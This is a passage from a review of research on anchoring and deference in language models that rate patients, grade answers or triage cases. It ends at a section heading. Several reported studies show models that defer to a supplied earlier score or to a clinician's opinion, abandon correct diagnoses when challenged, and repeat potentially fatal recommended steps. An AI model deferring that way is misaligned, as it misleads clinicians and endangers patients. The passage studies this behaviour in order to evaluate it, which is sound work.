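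The notes could also create an apparent improvement. Matsumura and colleagues acknowledge that psychiatrists who expected clozapine to work may have recorded fewer symptoms as treatment went on, and that assessments are more thorough at admission than near discharge. With only about four sentences per note, fewer questions could easily lead to fewer recorded symptoms. The study had no comparison group, and patients often start a new drug when they are especially ill, so some would probably have improved without it.

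Averaging many separate ratings can reduce random error without using old scores. Each patient had about 25 notes at baseline and 43 to 56 in each treatment phase. If the errors in single ratings were independent, averaging 25 of them would cut the typical error to a fifth of its size without shrinking a real change between phases. But averaging cannot correct an error shared by all the notes in a phase, such as one caused by less thorough questioning before discharge. A clinic that sees a patient twice a year also has too few notes to average.

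## How an earlier score pulls a later rating

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65 (recounted in Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*). An unrelated number can also affect how people judge a patient. In an experiment by Lewinson and Katz (2019, *Pain Intensity Ratings are Altered by Prior Exposure*), 385 people read about a patient with chronic pain. Some then spun a number wheel secretly set to stop at 2 or 8, and the number altered their ratings of the patient's pain.

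Researchers can use the same design on a language model by keeping the interview fixed and changing only the earlier score in the prompt. They have to assign that score at random because old and new scores are correlated in real records, so the model's rating would tend to be close to the March score even if that score had no effect on it.

Psychologists measure the pull by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, that gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. This "anchoring index" is the same as the weight on the earlier score in the weighting formula, except that here the earlier number is irrelevant and should get no weight. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as typical values in human experiments.

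### Low earlier scores for unchanged texts

Kapetanovic and colleagues at Infobip, a communications company, studied language models that grade written answers. In automated grading systems, a rejected answer goes back for revision, and the prompt for the next grading can include its old score.

GPT-5.2 wrote 20 answers for the experiment, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers asked for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced any answer that was clearly excellent or poor. Eight other models then graded each answer from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The answers never changed, but the prompt had three versions:

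- the task, the answer and the scoring rubric only
- the same, with a note that the answer was a revision
- the same, with a block that gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99

They ran every combination 100 times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 attempted ratings, 185,271 were usable. The table compares the prompt containing the score block with the plain prompt.

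| Model | Shift in score | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
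| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained a low earlier score, although the effect was tiny for two of them. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Among the three Llama models, the smallest model's scores shifted most and the middle one's shifted least. Temperature made little difference. The type of text mattered more, with an average shift of −0.05 for code review and between −0.28 and −0.34 for the other three types.

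The ranking of the models depends on how the shift is measured. Cohen's d divides the shift by the spread of a model's scores. By this measure, Llama-3.2-3B moved most (−0.71), and Claude-4.5-Sonnet, whose scores varied far more to begin with, came fourth (−0.44).

Some of the fall could be a ceiling effect, because an answer that already scores close to 5 has little room to rise. To check, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and text that averaged between 3.0 and 4.5 on the plain prompt. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the ceiling cannot explain the whole effect. But all the earlier scores were below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise a rating by as much.

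### The value of the score or its presence

If an earlier score pulls the new rating towards it, a lower earlier score should lower the rating more. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing answer, using earlier scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average rating was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the note about revision and 4.36 with the score block. They also recorded the probability the model gave to each possible digit of its score, which was 0.93 for the digit 5 without the block. With the block, the probability of a 4 was almost exactly 1, whichever earlier score the prompt contained. They call this a threshold-like pattern, in which adding the block changes the rating but changing the number inside it makes little further difference.

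The digit probabilities must refer only to the digit before the decimal point, because the average rating with the block was 4.36 although nearly all the probability was on 4. They are therefore too coarse to show a change from 4.2 to 4.5.

GPT-4.1 also behaved differently on another text, a summary that the researchers used to test remedies. Its rating of this summary rose by 0.27 points for every point added to the earlier score. The four earlier scores averaged 2.48, which is 1.77 points below the plain rating of 4.25. A weight of 0.27 on the earlier score would therefore lower the average rating by 0.48 points (0.27 × 1.77), close to the actual fall of 0.43. Ordinary weighted averaging fits this text well without a threshold. Of the three Llama models that the researchers probed, only the smallest showed anything like the threshold pattern, and the other two models' ratings hardly changed.

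The two patterns would have different effects in a clinic. Suppose a model that reads only the September interview would rate the young man 38. If it also sees the March score of 50 and gives that score a weight of 0.27, it would rate him 41, and his recorded improvement would shrink from 12 points to 9. If only the presence of an earlier score mattered, every follow-up rating would shift by the same amount. Changes between follow-ups would then be correct, but the change from the first visit, which has no earlier score, to the second would be wrong.

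The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the earlier score from the effect of the text around it. The score block also included an attempt number and was laid out differently from the simple note about revision. "Attempt 4" suggests that the answer has already failed several times, which might lower a rating even without a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these effects would require a matching block with an irrelevant number in it.

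*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used a control of this kind with 100 general-knowledge questions. Before each question came a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low number, a high number or, in the control, a string of X's of the same length. The models chose from nine possible answers. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, low numbers lowered the average answer by 14 percent of the range between the options, and high numbers raised it by 20 percent. In instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 6 and 2 percent. A number alone can therefore move an answer, though the number in the sentence was also one of the nine options, which may have made it easier to choose.

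### Wrong labels in compliance data

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used company data with human labels. A compliance system had classified 441 messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The original classifier, Llama-3-8B, was right about 219 and wrong about 222. GPT-4.1 then classified the campaigns again.

The researchers tested whether GPT-4.1 would correct the old label in the 222 errors. It corrected 48 campaigns (21.6 percent) without seeing the label and 25 (11.3 percent) when the prompt contained it. The note about revision alone did not lower the rate, which was 23.0 percent. GPT-4.1 repeated the same wrong label in 82 percent of these cases when the label was in the prompt, but also in 66 percent when it had never seen it. The two models evidently made many of the same mistakes, so a repeated error is weak evidence of anchoring.

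The researchers randomly assigned a wrong label to each of the 219 campaigns that the classifier had got right. Showing GPT-4.1 that label lowered its accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 campaigns it had classified correctly without the label, it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 (10.2 percent).

These figures describe the harm from labels that are always wrong. The original classifier's labels were right for 50 percent of the campaigns, about as often as GPT-4.1 was without a label (215 of 441, or 49 percent). Showing GPT-4.1 the original labels might therefore have done no harm overall, but Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test that.

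### A changed risk estimate in real patient records

No published study appears to have randomised an earlier score on a symptom severity scale, such as the BPRS or the PHQ-8, and measured its effect on a language model's new rating. In the closest test, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, real intensive-care records and asked how likely a patient was to need a ventilator within the next 24 hours (*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*). The prompt also included a risk estimate presented as the model's own from the previous assessment, usually six hours earlier.

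Zeng and Zhang gave the model each of 4,574 patient snapshots five times, keeping the clinical data identical and changing only the earlier risk estimate, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Because every snapshot received all five values, the earlier estimate contained no information about the patient. Raising it from 10 to 90 percent raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average, an anchoring index of 0.33 (the shift divided by the 80-point increase). In a second group of patients, for whom the model estimated the risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure, the shift was 24.5 points.

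When the supplied risk was 10 or 90 percent, the new estimate missed the outcome by an average of 33 percentage points if the supplied risk pointed toward the actual outcome, and 59 points if it pointed away from it. Without an earlier estimate, Qwen3-8B barely distinguished patients who would need a ventilator from those who would not (AUROC 0.545, where 0.5 is chance), so it had little basis for departing from the supplied number. Zeng and Zhang did not repeat this test with larger models, and a model that read the records better might rely less on that number.

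Other clinical experiments put a number in the prompt without randomising it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave four open-weight models six invented cases of acute pain. In a pilot, each case stated the patient's own pain rating, between 7 and 10, and the models returned exactly that number in 61 to 100 percent of replies. In the main study, the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour. Each pilot case had only one rating, so the pilot results don't establish how closely the replies would have followed a different one. Repeating a patient's current rating may be the right answer, since patients are usually the best source on their own pain.

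### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

To reduce the old score's influence on the rating of the summary described above, Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a prompt stating that earlier scores and revision details must not influence the judgement. Another prompt asked GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion separately, with evidence, before choosing a score.

| Prompt | Average without score block | Average with score block | Shift | Rise in rating per point of earlier score |
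|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning stopped the rating from following the value of the earlier score, but the rating still fell by almost half a point when the block was included. Step-by-step reasoning increased both the fall and the dependence on the value. Each instruction also raised the rating when there was no earlier score, so adding such an instruction changes the scale. A clinic that introduced the warning halfway through a patient's treatment could mistake the effect of the new prompt for a change in the patient.

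The compliance data gave a more favourable result for the warning.

| Measure | Plain | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old errors corrected, label hidden | 21.6% | 36.9% | 29.7% |
| Old errors corrected, label shown | 11.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Accuracy on the other 219, no label | 76.3% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy on the other 219, wrong label shown | 68.5% | 62.6% | 74.4% |
| Correct answers that flipped to the wrong label | 10.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% |

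With the warning, showing a wrong label did not lower accuracy on the 219 campaigns that the classifier had originally got right, though the true effect could be a loss or gain of about five percentage points. The label still reduced the share of the classifier's original errors that GPT-4.1 corrected. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 corrected more of those errors but made more mistakes on the other campaigns, even when it saw no label.

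Zeng and Zhang found that weakening the pull doesn't necessarily improve the estimates. They gave Qwen3-8B its own real earlier assessments and tried two instructions. The first was to form an estimate from the current data before considering the earlier assessment. The second was a warning that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date. Both slightly reduced the pull towards the old estimate, by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. The first had no clear effect on accuracy, and the second slightly increased the average error, by 0.4 points. A general warning is an instruction to trust all earlier assessments less, including the accurate ones.

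### Which models resist, and where the pull arises

Models trained to reason at length before answering may resist anchoring more than the results of simply telling a model to reason would suggest. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 100 questions, most of them about facts the models were unlikely to know. For 60 questions, the model had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number before giving its own estimate. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and larger than a set threshold.

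The share of anchored questions ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode to about 61 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The share was 25 percent for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, and 27 percent for GPT-4o. Irrelevant statements had less effect than the higher-or-lower questions in most models, and in Qwen3-235B they affected only 5 percent of questions. These percentages may include effects other than anchoring, because the measures ignore direction, so a large, consistent move away from the number counts as well as a move towards it.

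The Llama results from Kapetanovic and colleagues show that smaller models are not always the most affected. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also reports large differences among six open-source models, most of which moved towards the anchor. The study used alternative questions and anchors because models may have memorised well-known experiments such as the wheel of fortune.

Huang and colleagues then looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They used activation patching, which means corrupting part of the input, restoring the model's original internal values at one place, and checking how much of the original answer comes back. If restoring a layer brings back much of the answer, that layer matters. In ten anchored questions, the words of the anchoring hint mattered only before the middle layers. They conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect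 that later reasoning can dilute.

Later work supports this for Llama but not for every model. Owusu and colleagues estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the pull. The important connections were in earlier layers in Llama-3.1-8B, but in middle and later layers in Qwen2.5-7B. Within a model, about two thirds of the most important connections were the same for low and high numbers. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, changed which connections mattered most. A correction developed for one version may therefore fail on the next, so a clinic should repeat any test of anchoring when it changes its model.

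The remedies Huang and colleagues tried had mixed results. A prompt that made the model set out a standard for judging before it answered reduced the share of anchored questions from 35 to 25 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at about 40 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Giving Llama relevant background knowledge raised its share to 51 percent, and asking Qwen to revise its own answer raised its share to 48 percent.

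### Several items rated in one response

A model can also produce its own anchors, because each score it writes becomes part of the text it uses to generate the next. When it rates all 24 BPRS items in one response, the anxiety score could influence the depression score even if the prompt contains no patient history.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found signs that an earlier score influences later ones when GPT-4 rates news summaries. GPT-4 rated four qualities of each summary in a single response, starting with coherence and then consistency (factual agreement with the article). Its scores for these two qualities correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. A summary can read smoothly and still get the facts wrong, so the two scores should differ more often than GPT-4's did.

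The gap between 0.979 and 0.315 probably exaggerates the anchoring. The experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, and such a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. GPT-4 may also have formed one overall impression of each summary and based every score on it. Unlike anchoring, this halo effect need not depend on the order of the scores. Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to different positions in the response, using the weaker GPT-3.5, and the order seemed to matter slightly. The rank correlation between GPT-3.5's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came last.

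A larger study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), compared 12 language models with trained human raters on 2,377 student essays. When a model gave several sub-scores in one response, they reflected a common impression of the essay. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request halved this effect. The study found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in the models than in the human raters, which suggests that people have a similar problem.

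Agreement between item ratings can mislead. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 artificial raters, and applied them to 189 real interviews about depression. The ratings of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms agreed closely with one another, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Across the raters, this agreement was unrelated to how well they identified people above the questionnaire's cutoff. A model can base all eight ratings on one overall impression, even when that impression is wrong.

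Shared errors matter most for totals. If each of the 24 BPRS item ratings has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total's error has a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9 points. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, that standard deviation is √(24 + 24 × 23 × 0.3), or about 13.8 points. This may be one reason Kebe and colleagues got more accurate depression totals by asking for one item at a time. Separate requests also stop an earlier score for one item from affecting the others, provided each request contains only its own item's history.

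### From random numbers to real scores

A real earlier score can sometimes justify as much pull as these experiments found, or more. GPT-4.1 gave the earlier score a weight of 0.27 with the summary, and Qwen3-8B gave it a weight of 0.33 with the intensive-care records. In the worked example for the BPRS, the justified weight was 0.57, so a model that gave a genuine March score a weight of 0.3 would be giving it too little weight. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* makes a similar point about doctors, who can benefit from a well-founded reference point such as the known frequency of a disease.

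The models also had no way to know that the scores were random, because Kapetanovic and colleagues presented them as genuine earlier evaluations. A sensible human grader might have given them some weight too. The experiments therefore show what happens when a plausible earlier score is wrong. In a clinic, a wrong score could come from a typing error, another patient's file or a model's own misreading of the March interview.

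Including a correct score in the prompt can make a model's ratings more accurate. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) asked three models to rate 98 research papers in the health professions from 1 to 4. When the prompt contained the human reviewers' score, the share of papers that Llama-3.1-405B rated correctly rose from 64 to 84 percent. Preiss and Yang also tried every score from 1 to 4 for the same papers. The final rating matched the supplied score 32 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected if a model ignored it. The correlation between supplied and final scores was 0.32, so the models followed the supplied score to some extent but did not simply copy it.

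When the human score led a model to raise a rating that had been too low, the model's written review usually changed too, with more about the paper's strengths and less about its weaknesses. If clinical ratings behave the same way, a clinician can't detect anchoring by checking whether the model's explanation fits its score.

The pull may also vary between the items of a scale. Owusu and colleagues cite work by two of them in which models were more susceptible to anchors when they were less confident, even when their answers were accurate. On the BPRS, the uncertain items would include symptoms the interview didn't cover. If nobody asked the young man about hallucinations in September, his March score for that item may be the best evidence, and a strong pull towards it would be reasonable. But if he said clearly that the voices had stopped, the same pull would hide his recovery.

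## Whether models revise an earlier clinical judgement

An earlier judgement can also reach the model in words. The September prompt for the young man might include a colleague's remark that he is much the same as in March, or the model's own earlier assessment. The young man might also open the interview by complaining that he still feels unwell, and mention only later that the voices stopped in May.

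If the rating hardly moves, the model may have missed the remark about the voices, given it too little weight, or deferred to the colleague or to its own previous answer. A clinic needs to know which, because a prompt that helps a model find symptoms won't help if the model already finds them but repeats the colleague's view.

### The opening complaint in emergency triage

Most emergency departments in the United States sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse first hears the chief complaint, then collects vital signs and history that may change the level. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether six models revise their rating during such a conversation.

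Language models turned 425 real emergency records into simulated conversations between nurse and patient, and two emergency clinicians wrote 50 more. The models being tested rated each conversation at five checkpoints: after the first four turns, which contain the complaint, and after each further quarter of the remaining turns. Each prompt contained the conversation so far but not the model's previous rating, so deference to an earlier answer cannot explain the results.

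The table shows agreement with the true level for the 425 cases, measured by a weighted kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the error.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
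| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

Every model did worse at every checkpoint than on the complete records, and reading the rest of the conversation did not help. The decline between the first and last checkpoints is statistically clear only for the two Qwen models. The 50 clinician-written conversations had no complete records for comparison. Agreement on them ranged from 0.41 to 0.69, which overlaps the range for complete records in the other cases, and no model clearly improved between the first and last checkpoints.

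Three clinicians then rated 50 of the simulated conversations. At each checkpoint, they could commit to a level or wait for more of the conversation. Their agreement with the true level was between 0.887 and 0.943 (the paper's abstract gives 0.929 as the upper figure). The best model under the same rules, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.295. Most models committed earlier than the clinicians, but waiting would not have brought their agreement up to the clinicians', since no model exceeded 0.46 on the full set even after reading each conversation to the end.

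The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained the necessary information. The scores are surprisingly high for clinicians with three months to two years of emergency experience, so the simulated cases may be more clear-cut than real ones.

### Moving the complaint to the end

Srirag and colleagues removed or moved parts of the simulated conversations to find out which turns the ratings depended on. Removing the four opening turns lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by 0.03 to 0.21, depending on the model. Removing blocks of later turns changed agreement at the last checkpoint by at most about 0.02. The researchers conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint.

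Another of their tests casts doubt on that conclusion, at least if anchoring means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. When they moved the opening turns to the end or shuffled the conversation, agreement at the last checkpoint was about the same as with the original order. The complaint apparently affects the models' judgements wherever it appears.

Even removing the complaint altogether lowered agreement at the last checkpoint by only 0.01 to 0.09. The models could partly reconstruct the complaint from the other turns, so the rest of the conversation must repeat much of it. The results are consistent with models learning a limited amount from the complaint and almost nothing more from the later evidence. Agreement can also stay similar while individual ratings change, if some become more accurate and others less.

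### Evidence that models find but do not use

Models can find relevant evidence in the later turns if prompted to. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each listed warning signs from those turns, and their lists shared an average of 3.8 signs in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. In the clinician-written conversations, the averages were 5.0 and 0.8.

Srirag and colleagues also measured surprisal for the four open-weight models. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the true level, so a higher value means a lower probability. Guessing evenly among five levels gives 1.61. In the simulated conversations, average surprisal for Qwen 3.5 27B rose from 2.51 after the complaint to 3.71 at the end, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 8 to 2 percent. It also rose for the other three models. In the clinician-written conversations,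 it rose for three of the four models and fell for the other.

The models therefore started worse on this measure than if they had given every level equal probability, and they became more confident in wrong levels as evidence arrived. A few cases where the correct level was given a probability near zero can raise the average a lot, which may be why agreement changed much less.

Together, these tests suggest that the models extract the evidence but weigh it badly. They don't establish this, because the warning-sign test and the probability test used different models. Also, a model that lists warning signs on request may still overlook them when choosing a level.

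The models also avoided the ends of the scale, as GPT-5 did with the clock drawings. Most of their ratings were 2 or 3, and all six rated many of the most urgent cases as less urgent than they were. The models agreed with one another far more than with the true levels, so combining their ratings by vote would keep the errors they share.

Extended reasoning was off in the main runs. Turning it on did not generally help, and at the last checkpoint it lowered agreement for all six models in the simulated conversations. But GPT-5.5 improved at the first checkpoint, from 0.316 to 0.366.

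Zeng and Zhang's study of intensive-care records gives more direct evidence that models weigh new information poorly. They kept the preceding assessment the same and made the patient's respiratory data better or worse by matched amounts. Models responded more strongly to worsening than to improvement. When the evidence was moderate or strong, this remained true after adjusting for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall. Deferring to the earlier assessment would not by itself produce this difference, which resembles the missed improvements in the synthetic counselling courses.

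### Evidence that models do not request

A model that conducts the interview can also miss a change by never asking about it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models had to request test results one at a time. They obtained about 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last. Models that obtained more information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

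Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66 percent) were still not fully right in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues describe this as anchoring, but the last round also required a more exact diagnosis, often including a molecular subtype. About half of the diagnoses that were right in the first round lost full marks because they lacked this detail, so missing detail explains much of the result. Models also differed widely in how often they corrected themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

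### The model's own previous answer

Models can change their answers more when they can see their previous ones. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, a paper from a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They invented two patients competing for treatment. The treatment had an 85 percent chance of success for Person A and a slightly lower chance for Person B, and would benefit both equally if it worked. Four models divided a probability of 1 between the two patients, according to who should have priority.

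The models then answered again after receiving one new sentence, such as "Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." The second question either continued the conversation, so the model's first answer was visible, or came in a fresh prompt with the same facts. If models defer to their previous answers, the new sentence should have less effect when the first answer is visible.

The results with and without the first answer visible clearly differed in 16 of 32 comparisons (four models times eight personal attributes). In 11 of the 16, the shift towards Person B was larger when the first answer was visible. When the sentence about caregiving was added, the share of GPT-5-mini runs favouring Person B rose by 81 percentage points with the first answer visible and by 2.5 points when it was not visible. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, for which the shift was usually smaller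 when the first answer was visible, as would happen if the model deferred to that answer.

Repeating the question without new information caused no clear shift, and neither did adding that one patient had an even case number. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models take a new sentence in a follow-up question as a hint that its content should matter, which would be deference to the person asking. More loaded wording, such as "disadvantaged background", often increased the shift, which fits this explanation.

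The instructions told the models to focus on clinical factors, so a larger revision was not a better one here. The effect may also be weaker in other models, since GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no shift in small tests of the two most influential attributes.

Adding "he has returned to work" to an existing conversation could change the young man's rating more than including the same fact in a new prompt.

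Using real intensive-care records, Zeng and Zhang found that when the preceding judgement changed a model's estimate, the error increased more often than it decreased. The same was true for a second outcome.

### A clinician's opinion

The strongest evidence that models defer to a person comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, in which Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models ran in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then from the case plus a clinician's opinion. The researchers prompted it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

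The expert opinion listed several diagnoses, including the right one. The misleading opinion left out the right diagnosis and recommended poor next steps. For six of the configurations, the table shows how often the model's own list contained the right diagnosis.

| Model | No opinion | Expert opinion | Misleading opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% |
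| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% |

Across all 21 configurations, expert opinions raised the figure by an average of 20.4 percentage points and misleading opinions lowered it by 5.4. On these averages, including an opinion improves the model's list if at least 21 percent of opinions contain the right diagnosis (5.4 / (20.4 + 5.4)). For GPT-4o, the threshold is about 46 percent.

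This calculation overstates the benefit of the opinions, because a model can improve by copying a diagnosis the clinician already has. It may also understate the harm, because the misleading opinion left out the right answer without adding a persuasive wrong one.

Opinions from real clinicians could lower accuracy much more in particular cases. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of diagnoses that clinicians had written for six other cases based on real patients. In one case, lists without the right diagnosis reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 90 to 2 percent. In three others, such lists had no effect because GPT-4o always included the right diagnosis.

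Clinicians had judged some of the misleading next steps to be potentially fatal. On average, a model configuration repeated 32 percent of these at least once in 20 runs, and 5 percent in more than half of the runs.

### Stating the clinician's uncertainty

Lopez and colleagues tested a simple remedy on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They began the clinician's opinion with a statement of low confidence, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". With this statement added, misleading opinions no longer clearly reduced the chance that GPT-5's or Gemini's list contained the right diagnosis. Claude's success rate with a misleading opinion rose from 67.3 to 73.0 percent, slightly above its rate with no opinion.

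The models still benefited from expert opinions, even with the same statement attached, though the benefit was smaller for the diagnosis that a model ranked first. When the opinions were misleading, the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude ranked the right diagnosis first from 35.9 to 43.0 percent, but it made little difference for GPT-5 or Gemini.

Lopez and colleagues also tried telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced, both with and without the statement of uncertainty. On average across the three remedies, the share of moderately harmful steps that models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2 to 1.2 percent. For potentially fatal steps, the share fell only slightly, from 3.7 to 2.9 percent.

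Nobody has tested this wording with severity ratings. A colleague could write in a note "probably unchanged since March, but I only saw him briefly", which would also tell the model why the colleague is unsure.

### Arguments and bare assertions

A model that resists bad advice may also resist good advice. In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues had each model choose a final diagnosis, which a clinician then disputed. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right.

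| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o and Llama agreed with almost any opinion they were given, right or wrong. Reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct. The reasoning version of Qwen3 kept nearly nine in ten of its errors after being given the right answer with reasons. A clinic that tested only for resistance to wrong opinions would miss this and prefer that version.

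The clinicians' arguments contained supporting reasons, so a switch could reflect persuasion as well as deference. A bare assertion adds only the clinician's authority. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned 16.5 percent of its right answers after a bare assertion, compared with 45.7 percent after an argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 73.9 percent after an assertion and 42.9 percent after an argument, which looks much more like deference.

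### Irrelevant details in psychiatric risk scores

A model that weighs information poorly can also give a distorted score when the prompt contains no earlier judgement. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) created 50 synthetic patients and asked four models for each patient's risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. The basic profile had 15 features, such as age, diagnosis, sleep and a depression category. The researchers then added, five at a time, up to 50 details they considered clinically insignificant, such as eye colour, pet preference, liking chocolate and picking up litter.

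They measured how far each patient's average score moved, in either direction, from the score for the basic profile. The first five details produced the largest single shift. After correction for multiple tests, further details increased the shift under all four prompt wordings for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores were most stable when the prompt asked for expert clinical judgement, and asking for formal, causal logic generally made them less stable.

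Panda and colleagues added the details in random batches, so they could not isolate the effect of each one. They also asked the models to explain their scores. In some explanations, having a driving licence added 0.5 to the risk, being bilingual subtracted 0.5, and donating blood subtracted 0.2, supposedly because it showed an interest in health. These explanations may not reflect what changed the score.

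The first shift may be partly random. Each score was an average of five runs, and two such averages usually differ a little even when the prompt stays the same. The study did not repeat the basic profile to measure this difference. Some of the added details, such as exercise and relationship status, may also be relevant to psychiatric risk.

The audit supports the explanation that models fail to weigh evidence, since they gave weight to details that mostly deserved none. It did not test earlier scores or interviews, but the young man's March transcript would add many such details to the September prompt, along with any information about his symptoms.

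## Histories that a model has summarised or written

After ten years of appointments, a patient's interviews and notes may fill hundreds of pages. Sending all of them with every request is slow and expensive, so software often shortens the history first. It can retrieve the few visits that best match a question, have a model summarise the history, or store extracted facts such as "heard voices in March" for later searches. The rating model in September may therefore receive only the parts of the young man's March interview that another model kept, and the March score may also come from a model. Omissions and errors from these earlier steps are hard to notice in September.

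### Eight ways to supply a history

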